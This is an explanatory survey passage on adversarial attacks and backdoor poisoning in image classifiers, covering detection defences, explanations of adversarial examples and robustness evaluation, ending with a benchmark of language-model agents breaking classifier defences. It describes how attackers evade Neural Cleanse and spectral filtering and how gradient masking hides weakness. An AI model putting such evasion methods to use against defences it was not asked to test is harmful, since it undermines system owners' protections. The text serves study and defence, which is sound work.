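Publishers can prevent attacks through expired domains by recording a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes whenever the file changes. The downloading software then discards any picture whose hash doesn't match the recorded one. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six of the collections adopted hashes.

The hash check also discards a lot of harmless data. Of 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A website that resizes or recompresses a picture changes its hash. A looser hash that tolerates resizing would keep more pictures, but an attacker could craft a poisoned picture that matches it. A hash also doesn't help if the picture was already poisoned when the publisher recorded the hash.

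### Searching the data for poison

Other defences look for poisoned examples by their effect on the network. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced a filter that first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, it subtracts the average features from each example's features and finds the direction in which the remaining differences are largest. It removes the examples that lie furthest along that direction, and the owner trains a new network on the rest.

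Suppose 90 genuine speed-limit signs are at 0 along this direction and 10 mislabelled stop signs are at 10. The average is 1, so the squared distances from it are 1 for the genuine signs and 81 for the poisoned ones, which makes the poison easy to find. In the original experiments, the filter often removed every poisoned example. The error rate on images with the trigger was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

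Activation clustering, introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), uses a similar idea. It sorts the examples with each label into two groups by the activity of the network's last hidden layer. The network may give a speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker the same label, but for different reasons, so they should fall into different groups.

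Both methods fail if the poisoned examples have the same features as the clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that keeps the visible trigger out of the training images. The researchers ran the spectral filter on the class they had poisoned, in which 100 of the 800 images were poisoned, and had it flag 135 images. In most tests it flagged none of the poisoned images, and in its best test it flagged about half of them.

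### Reconstructing the trigger

The buyer of a finished network may not have its training data. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches the network itself for a trigger. For each label, it computes the smallest pattern that makes the network give that label to images of every other class. A backdoor provides a shortcut to one label, so the pattern for that label should be unusually small.

Suppose Neural Cleanse reconstructs patterns of sizes 12, 80, 90, 100 and 105 for five labels. The median size is 90, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse divides each pattern's distance from the median size by 1.48 times the median distance, so the smallest pattern gets 78 / 14.8, or about 5.3. A value above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor (*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). The network's owner can then add the reconstructed pattern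 to clean images, keep their correct labels, and retrain the network to ignore the pattern.

Neural Cleanse's search for triggers takes time because it treats each label separately. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports 5.2 hours for a face-recognition network with 1,286 labels. The search can also raise false alarms. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), it found effective "triggers" even for labels with no backdoor, including a pattern for "airplane" that looked like an aeroplane.

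An attacker who knows how Neural Cleanse works can evade it. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) reports that Neural Cleanse detected the attacks when the trigger made the model assign inputs from every class to one label. When the researchers planted a backdoor for every label, it detected none, because no pattern was unusually small compared with the others.

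### Defences in 2025 and 2026

The original tests of these defences often reveal little about how they perform elsewhere. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran over 3,000 new experiments. More than 73% of the defences in those papers had been tested on the tiny images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knew about the defence.

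On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the spectral filter did much worse than in its original tests. Averaged over several attacks and networks, triggers still worked 41.4% of the time when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, and 95.3% of the time when 20% was. Two other defences cut the success of some simple triggers to 1% or less and kept accuracy between 60% and 70%. Against Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack, the best compromise still let the trigger work about 22% of the time and left accuracy at about 53%.

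Metasift was the only defence that worked on the much larger ImageNet collection. It kept average accuracy at about 71% and the success of three attacks below 1%, but all three attacks used wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, Metasift reduced accuracy to 12.6% even without an attack. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, so their results probably underestimate what careful tuning could achieve. But a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has little basis for tuning.

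Repairing a backdoored network can do damage that the usual measurements don't show. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair on CIFAR-100 that reduced a trigger's success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 percentage points. Yet in each of three repetitions, accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points. With 100 equally common classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, which small gains in other classes can hide. The paper also cites two studies in which backdoors returned after a repair seemed to have removed them. One of the studies found that they could recover quickly.

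## Why accurate classifiers have these weaknesses

Poisoning is easy to explain, because a network trained on tampered examples learns the patterns in them. It is harder to explain why a classifier trained on untampered data, which makes few errors on ordinary pictures, can be made to misclassify almost any of them by a small change. An explanation also has to fit the earlier findings that random noise of the same size rarely causes these errors and that a change crafted for one network often misleads another.

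Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples might be scattered among pictures the way fractions are scattered among numbers. Every number has fractions as close to it as you like, but a number picked at random is almost certain not to be a fraction. Similarly, every picture might have adversarial examples near it, even though they almost never turn up by chance. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that this does not explain why training would produce such a strange classifier.

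### Near-linear behaviour in many dimensions

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes these weaknesses to neural networks being too linear rather than too nonlinear, which lets many tiny changes to an input add up as they do in a linear classifier. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers altered a picture of a 4 by larger and larger amounts in the FGSM direction. The network's scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels stayed the same over a wide range of ε. The errors therefore fill broad regions instead of tiny pockets, which makes two networks' regions more likely to overlap. The researchers also gave a linear classifier the digits they had crafted for a deep network. When both classifiers were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

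A third classifier, a radial basis function (RBF) network, responds strongly only to inputs near a stored pattern. It misread 55.4% of digits crafted with FGSM, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. This result fits the theory. However, RBF networks do not generalise well enough to replace ordinary networks.

Tanay and Griffin dispute the role of dimension. In the earlier worked example, a picture with ten times as many numbers needed a tenth of the change to each, but only because its score stayed at +5. The score would normally be ten times as high too, so the attacker would need to change each number by as much as before. Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200. Misleading a linear classifier on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large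 ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases if spread evenly.

They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives the pixels in the right half about equal weight. An attacker can change the label only by shifting the right half past mid-grey, which anyone would notice. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to cause the weakness.

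*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether networks are linear near an image. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the paper's algorithm finds every join on a straight line between two images. The line from an image to its FGSM copy crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did. If the linear explanation were exactly right, both images would lie on the same piece. Gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces, so they were more linear than ordinary networks.

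These results rule out the strict version of the theory but not a looser one. FGSM does mislead ordinary networks, so the starting gradient must point in a useful direction even where it predicts the size of the effect badly. The finding about robust networks is also weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because a network can be almost linear and still have a slope too gentle for an attacker to exploit.

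### A boundary too close to the data

Tanay and Griffin propose instead that the boundary between two classes can tilt until it runs close to the data. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers. The first is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second stays between −0.001 and 0.001 for both. One classifier uses the sign of the first number, and another uses the sign of the first number plus 100 times the second. Both label every ordinary picture correctly, but an attacker has to change the first number by more than 1 to fool the first classifier and can fool the other by changing the second number by about 0.01.

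Ordinary test pictures don't reveal the tilt, because they hardly vary in the direction of the tilt. Random noise rarely reveals it either, because the effects of the noise mostly cancel out, as in the linear example. The tilt resembles the backdoor that used an always-dark pixel, but nobody planted it.

In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, the tilt of the decision boundary depended on regularisation, a setting that discourages a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. Strong regularisation kept the boundary away from the data, while the strongest adversarial examples appeared when regularisation was weak. They did not show that adjusting this setting would remove the weakness in a deep network.

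### Patterns that people do not use

In the tilting example, the second number has nothing to do with cats or dogs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the directions attackers exploit often do contain real information about the label. They call any number computed from an image a feature, f(x), and measure its usefulness with and without an attack:

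usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ]
usefulness under attack = E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

Suppose each picture belongs to one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature's usefulness is the average, over all pictures, of its score multiplied by the label. Its usefulness under attack is the same average after an attacker has changed each picture, within a set limit, to make that product as low as possible. If ear shape scores +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of pictures, its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and faint changes to the pixels barely affect it. If a faint texture, rescaled to +1 or −1, always matches the label, its usefulness is 1, but this falls to −1 under attack if the attacker can reverse the texture within the limit. Training for accuracy alone favours the texture. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature "non-robust".

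To test whether real networks rely on these features, they built a training set as follows:

1. Take an ordinary training picture, such as a dog, and choose a target label, such as "cat".
2. Make a small change that causes an ordinarily trained network to label the picture "cat".
3. Put the altered picture in the new training set with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

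In one version, they chose each picture's target label at random. In the other, they gave every picture of a given class the same wrong label. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures, including those from a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
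| Altered pictures, one fixed target per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative. If every training picture labelled "cat" looks like a dog, a network that learned what people see would label real dogs as cats. The network still labelled many ordinary pictures correctly, so it must have learned something true about the classes from the attacker's faint changes.

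Non-robust features may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target set. The designs that learned most from it were also misled most often by transferred adversarial examples.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and that teach a new network nothing useful, so some adversarial examples have another cause. Goh found that visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-target version, but they do not explain the fixed-target result, where they point to the wrong label.

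Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether robust and non-robust features remain useful under other training methods. They built one set of pictures containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set with labels, and with three methods that need no labels, such as learning to remove noise from a picture. For each method, they divided the accuracy by the accuracy obtained from ordinary pictures. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, this ratio was 0.88 for robust features and 0.65 for non-robust ones when networks were trained with labels, and 0.86 and 0.14 when they learned to remove noise.

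Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training method, much as a backdoor trigger does. This weakens the claim that they are general properties of the pictures, but classifiers trained with labels remain vulnerable because the shortcuts still work there. Their other finding is more damaging to the work of Ilyas and colleagues, who had reported that ordinary training on robust features alone produces a fairly robust classifier. Li and colleagues found that much of this robustness disappeared under AutoAttack.

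Newer evidence for non-robust features comes from research on privacy. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied attackers who use a face-recognition network's weights to reconstruct the faces it learned from. They reversed the usual training against crafted inputs, so that the network relied more on non-robust features. For one network, the reconstruction success rate fell from 84% to 6.5%. Networks trained this way were more accurate than those with existing privacy defences but easier to mislead with small changes to their inputs. A network can thus recognise faces well from patterns that mean little to people. The experiment does not show that networks learn the same patterns in ordinary training.

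### When small changes must exist

Other researchers have tried to prove that no classifier could avoid the problem. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin give a simple example in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. Points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and a point's class depends on whether its first coordinate is positive or negative. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. If n is 10,000, the first coordinate is typically about 0.01 in size, and for at least 99% of points it is below 0.1 in size. A small change can therefore move nearly any point across the boundary between the classes, even if the classifier is perfect.

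Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, a separate paper from their work on poisoning, proved a similar theorem for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. It concerns any class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. A random picture from that class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of an image with another label, with a probability of at least

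1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how tightly the pictures of the class cluster, as their highest density relative to an even spread over all possible images. If two classes each fill half of the possible images evenly, U is 2 for each. With ε = 1, the theorem then guarantees that at least 99.94% of pictures are misclassified or vulnerable. In a 784-pixel digit image, an ε of 1 allows a change of only 0.036 to every pixel.

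The theorem also assumes that the classifier labels every possible image, including static. It might not apply to a classifier that could answer "don't know", though an attacker could then alter images to get that answer.

The guarantee is much weaker under L∞. With U = 2 and the common budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues show that some sets of images nearly match the limit, so the weakness is not only in the proof.

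### Whether natural images meet the assumptions

Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to be similar, so photographs cluster in a tiny part of the space of possible images, and U can be enormous. Suppose the digits of one class used only half the brightness range of each of their 784 pixels and were otherwise spread evenly. U would be 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, and the theorem would give no guarantee for ε below about 9.3. A change of that size, spread evenly, would alter every pixel by a third of its full range. Real digits cluster far more tightly than in this example.

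In the sphere example, a step across the boundary changes both the correct answer and the classifier's answer, so it does not produce an adversarial example in the usual sense. The theorem for images also counts any change in the classifier's label, whether or not the correct answer changes.

The theorem covers every classifier, including a person asked to sort all possible images. If people's labels really are stable under small changes, natural images cannot meet its assumptions closely enough for it to apply to changes of that size. Nobody can fully check this stability, because a person's gradient can't be computed, but the argument makes it hard to believe that the theorem explains errors caused by invisible changes.

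Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether these weaknesses are inevitable "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker and the norm, and nobody knows the exact distribution of natural images. They also prove that enlarging digits by repeating each pixel does not make the underlying problem easier to attack, which is consistent with Tanay and Griffin's view of image size. They compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixel values each with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The networks that classified photographs were far easier to mislead, even after training against attacks. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the photographs' greater variety, which lowers U.

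Some theorems derive a classifier's vulnerability from its ordinary errors. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used artificial data on spheres and proved that even a small error rate puts the average point close to a misclassified one. The errors of the networks they trained were nearly as far away as the proof allows, so the only way to move errors further away on such data is to make fewer of them. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes these results, which would not apply to an error-free classifier, from theorems that hold for every classifier.

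Other proofs restrict the classifier instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns untrained networks, whose weights are random. None of the twelve results that Bastounis and colleagues tabulate covers every classifier on every kind of data. One suggests a possible remedy, because it describes data on which every accurate network of a certain size is unstable but a larger network can be both accurate and stable. Bastounis and colleagues accept that there is a gap between the theorems and practice, but consider the theory a plausible high-level explanation.

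### Too few examples

A robust classifier may exist but be hard to learn from the available data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studies a model in which each class is a cloud of points around its own average. In the case it examines, one training example is enough for good ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy under L∞ needs many more. According to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), the number needed for robust accuracy grows at least in proportion to √d, where d is the number of values in each input.

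Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers, and each number is +1 for cats or −1 for dogs, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple linear classifier uses the numbers from a single cat example as its weights. New cats score about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so nearly all of them score above zero and get the right label.

Most of each weight is noise, however, and the average size of the weights is about 4. An attacker who may change each number by 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 × 4 × 10,000 = 20,000, which brings the average cat's score down to −10,000. If the classifier used the true averages as weights, each weight would be 1 and the same attacker could lower the score by only 5,000. Averaging 100 examples to set the weights brings the reduction close to 5,000. The noise in the weights mostly cancels out when the classifier scores an ordinary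 input, but the attacker can use every noisy weight to lower the score.

The proof is about an artificial model whose data form round clouds, and real photographs are not distributed that way. The rate also cannot be used to calculate how many photographs a real classifier would need. But the proof does show that robustness can take many more training examples to learn than high accuracy on ordinary inputs, even when a classifier can have both.

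### How people compare with robust networks

Image changes crafted to mislead networks may also affect people a little. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues reported that such changes slightly sway people who see a picture only briefly, and in 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues reported a small effect on people's choices. If people and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns, those patterns are unlikely to be pure accidents of training.

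Networks trained to resist attacks might classify images more as people do, because they have to stop relying on patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. Earlier work partly supports this. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers made images that a robust and an ordinary network labelled differently, people tended to agree with the robust network.

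Reznik and colleagues tested four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers put in different categories. Sixty people then chose between those two categories. Each classifier agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures generated to make it disagree with another. People's choices matched the majority choice of the other participants in 85.0% to 86.8% of cases.

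The design makes the average come out near 50%, because every choice agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers. The result still shows that none of the four clearly agreed with people more than the others did. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were unusually difficult for robust networks, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs. Even so, a network can evidently resist small changes without categorising things as people do.

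### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations can be true together. For example, a non-robust feature may affect the scores almost linearly, and a shortage of data can tilt a decision boundary by letting training fit noise. The theorems concern weakness that no training could remove, and the other explanations cover the additional weakness that ordinary training leaves.

The explanations make some different predictions. If a misleading direction is unrelated to the label, a network trained on pictures altered in that direction and relabelled should learn nothing about ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues found that such a network learned a great deal about them, while a network trained on Nakkiran's specially made examples learned nothing, so misleading directions can be either related or unrelated to the label. It remains unclear how common each kind is among the errors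 that attackers find in practice.

Adding ordinary training data would be another test. If noise from a small sample is the main cause, the weakness should shrink as the data grows, even without training against attacks. If networks rely on fragile but real patterns, more data should only make those patterns easier to learn. The inevitability theorems can be tested more directly. If a single classifier kept high robust accuracy on natural images within a given budget, that would show that no theorem rules out such accuracy at that budget.

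## Measuring how easily a classifier is misled

Nobody can check every possible change to an image, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking the classifier. Weak attacks give estimates that are too high, which has repeatedly made defences look much stronger than they were.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 940 of 1,000 unaltered test images, so its clean accuracy is 94%. Researchers then attack those 940 images within a fixed budget and fool the classifier on 240 of them. It still labels 700 images correctly, so its robust accuracy is 700 / 1,000 = 70%. The attack success rate counts only the images the classifier originally got right, so it is 240 / 940 = 25.5%.

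Attack success rate and robust accuracy can rank classifiers in opposite orders. If a second classifier labels only 600 clean images correctly and the attack fools it on 120 of those, its attack success rate is lower, at 20%, but its robust accuracy is also lower, at 48%.

The first classifier's 70% is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy on these images. Each of the 240 successful attacks proves that a misleading change exists, but the attack may have missed such changes on other images. If a better attack fooled the classifier on another 100 images, this bound would fall to 60%. A lower bound, known as certified accuracy, requires a mathematical proof.

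Testers therefore run several attacks on each image and count it as robust only if none of them fools the classifier. In the example, if one attack fooled the classifier on 200 images and another on 180, with 140 in common, the two together would have fooled it on 240.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking stops attacks such as PGD by making the gradient useless, but it leaves the adversarial examples in place. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the image. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so tiny changes have no effect on the score and the gradient is zero. PGD has no direction to follow, and the tester records a high robust accuracy. But an attacker with a budget of 0.04 can raise the pixel from 0.52 to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. This changes the classifier's input by 0.1, instead of the 0.04 possible without the defence.

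To get round this, the attacker runs the defence normally to classify an image, but computes the gradient as though the rounding step left each pixel unchanged. This is roughly right, because rounding never changes a pixel's value by much. The technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

*Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that gradient masking was common among published defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) says the 2018 paper broke eight defences, while Talluri counts seven, all from one conference in 2018.

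One sign of masking is that an attack without gradients, such as Square Attack, beats one that uses them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that in an undefended network, the loss rises quickly along the gradient and stays high. A loss that behaves differently is another sign of masking, because the gradient may not be pointing in a useful direction. The paper also reports signs of masking in two published training methods, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation. The public leaderboard RobustBench now lists both at under 37% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy of about 90%.

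### Adaptive attacks

BPDA is often part of an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. If the defence changes each image at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. If it rejects suspicious images, the attacker has to find a change that misleads the classifier and passes the check.

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences with adaptive attacks in 2020. They also argued that attackers learn more from a defence's code than from the paper describing it, which may be inaccurate. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They add that researchers seldom consider breaking a single defence publishable, so attack papers usually break many at once. A defence may therefore remain publicly unbroken because nobody has seriously attacked it.

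### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take expert work for each defence. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no adjustment:

1. **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It halves the step when progress stalls and resumes from the best point it has found. It tries to raise cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
2. **APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
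3. **FAB**, short for fast adaptive boundary, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels.
4. **Square Attack** is the random search described earlier, which needs no gradient.

The loss in the second attack is

−(correct label's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 9 for the correct label, 4 for the next and 1 for the third, the DLR loss is −(9 − 4)/(9 − 1) = −0.625. If a defence multiplies every score by 100, the predicted labels stay the same, but the cross-entropy loss becomes so close to zero that the computer rounds its gradient to zero, and APGD-CE gets stuck. The DLR loss is still −0.625, so APGD-DLR can continue.

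Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models. Talluri reports that in all but one case they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had claimed, often by more than 10 percentage points.

The amount of computation AutoAttack needs depends on the model. Scionis and colleagues recorded an average of 192 passes through the network per image for a model that AutoAttack misled every time, and 6,691 for one that kept 67.8% robust accuracy.

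### Masking in a trusted training method

Masking can also arise by accident. TRADES, a popular method of training networks to resist attack, rewards them for giving similar outputs for an image and an attacked copy of it. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with settings that differed only in the random seed. The table compares two of these runs.

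| Test | Accuracy, regular run | Accuracy, masked run |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD-CE | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| APGD-DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| All of AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

Someone choosing between the two runs by clean accuracy and 10-step PGD would pick the masked one, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is about half that of the regular run. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square Attack was the weakest against the regular run and by far the strongest against the masked one.

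Li and colleagues repeated the training ten times for each of several settings. They called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 percentage points higher under 10-step PGD than under Square Attack. With the settings in the table, 7 of 10 runs were unstable. Using 512 images per training step instead of 256 reduced this to none, while using 128 made all ten unstable. Doubling the weight given to similar outputs also helped, leaving no unstable runs with 256 images per step and one in ten with 128.

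The researchers suspect that the network overfits to the gradient attack used in training. During parts of an unstable run, the network labelled attacked training images more accurately than the originals, although a working attack should have lowered its accuracy.

To detect the problem during training, they calculate how much further the loss could still rise when an attack stops:

FOSC = max over allowed δ of ⟨x + δ − xₖ, ∇J(xₖ)⟩

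FOSC stands for first-order stationary condition. Here x is the original image, xₖ is the point where the attack stopped, ∇J(xₖ) is the gradient of the loss there, and the brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add them up". Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget is 0.04 and the final gradient is (2, −3). If the attack has changed the pixels by (+0.04, −0.04), the gradient indicates that no allowed move would raise the loss further, and FOSC is 0. If it has changed them by (+0.04, +0.04), switching the second change to −0.04 would add an estimated 3 × 0.08 = 0.24 to the loss, so FOSC is 0.24. A high value therefore means that the attack is incomplete. FOSC would not detect the rounding defence, though, because a gradient of zero also gives a FOSC of 0.

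### RobustBench's two columns

RobustBench applies the same test to every model on a given leaderboard. Its main CIFAR-10 leaderboard uses L∞ perturbations with ε = 8/255 and lists each model's clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and "best known" robust accuracy. It ranks models by their best known accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure if somebody has found a stronger attack.

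The second robust accuracy is listed because AutoAttack is not adaptive. In April 2026, MeanSparse had the highest AutoAttack figure, at 75.28%. It adds a processing step to the network that would otherwise have led the list, at 73.71%, so the step seemed to add about 1.6 percentage points. When testers ran APGD with BPDA to get past the step, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the original network. The same step seemed to improve another network from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the stronger attack reduced that to 68.94%.

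Another defence, based on a different kind of network block, had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack, the fifth-highest on the list. When testers attacked it with adversarial examples transferred from the network it was built on, its robust accuracy fell to 64.20%, which puts it sixteenth.

The largest gap is for a network that uses "k-winners-take-all", in which only the most active neurons in a layer pass on a signal. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, while Square Attack from 30 random starts, together with one extra run of APGD-CE, reduced it to 7.40%. RobustBench also cites an adaptive attack that reduced the accuracy of a different network with this defence to 0.16%.

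The two columns differ by more than one percentage point for only these four of the 99 entries. All four add an unusual component to an ordinary network, so AutoAttack seems more dependable for networks without one. However, matching figures don't show that anyone has tried a stronger attack. RobustBench has a column for flagging potentially unreliable AutoAttack results, but for many of the older models the entry is "Unknown".

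### From one budget to a curve

A leaderboard that uses a single budget can also mislead even if its attacks are perfect. Suppose researchers find the smallest change to each of five images that misleads each of two models.

| Model | Smallest misleading changes | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.03 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 0.02, 0.035, 0.04, 0.045, 0.06 | 80% | 20% |

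Model B looks better at the first budget and much worse at the second. Scionis and colleagues (2026) therefore use their combinations of minimum-change attacks to plot robust accuracy at every budget. They summarise each curve by dividing the area under it by the area for a hypothetical model that does as well on each image as the best tested model for that image.

They also ranked 30 existing models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places as the budget changed. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places. Part of this movement comes from budgets so large that every model does badly, where small differences can reorder the list. They found only one pair of models under L∞ that swapped places beyond the standard budget.

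The curves can save computing time. Further attacks can only lower a model's curve, so a developer can run a quick test on a new model and reject it if its curve is already below that of a thoroughly tested rival. The new model would also score lower than the rival under the full version of the same test. This doesn't prove that the rival is more robust, because the rival's curve is also only an upper bound on its robustness.

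At the standard L∞ budget, the new combinations did not improve on AutoAttack. With 12,000 passes per image, they matched or beat it on 5 of the 13 models held back for testing, but AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average. Scionis and colleagues also accept that the combinations can't fairly test a defence that masks its gradient, because they contain only gradient attacks.

### Measuring the effect of random changes

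Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if any change within the budget misleads the classifier. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the classifier still labels an image correctly after a random change. If one in 1,000 random changes to an image misleads the classifier, its probabilistic robustness on that image is 99.9%, but an attacker who finds such a change will always succeed.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks on both measures. The table shows three of them, all trained on CIFAR-10. The middle columns give the average chance that a correctly labelled image keeps its label when each pixel value changes at random by up to 0.03 (close to 8/255) or 0.12.

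| Training | Clean accuracy | Label survives noise of 0.03 | Label survives noise of 0.12 | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| Images with random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | Almost 0% |
| Images attacked with PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

Szegedy and colleagues found that a network that classifies digits can withstand random noise and still fail completely on inputs crafted to mislead it. Training with noise makes a network more resistant to noise but gives almost no protection against an attacker.

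Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on attacked images improves probabilistic robustness "for free", but their noise figures exclude images that the network misclassified without noise. Multiplying these figures by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network labels correctly both with and without noise. At a noise level of 0.03, this share is about 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the one trained on attacked images, so the ordinary network is still the better choice under faint noise. At 0.12, the shares are about 45% and 80%.

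Their results also show that a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. One network, trained to do well on the worst of several random changes, kept 33.45% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. When they changed the attack's objective to Carlini and Wagner's, its accuracy fell to 0.0%.

### AI agents that try to break defences

If software could design adaptive attacks, researchers could check far more defences. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether agents built on large language models can design them. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and must return altered images. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

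Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers and picked out 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run after a few hours' effort, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. This left 51 working versions of defences from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, whose code is written to be easy to analyse.

The conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), adds results for newer agents. All the models named in the table come from Anthropic.

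| Agent | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

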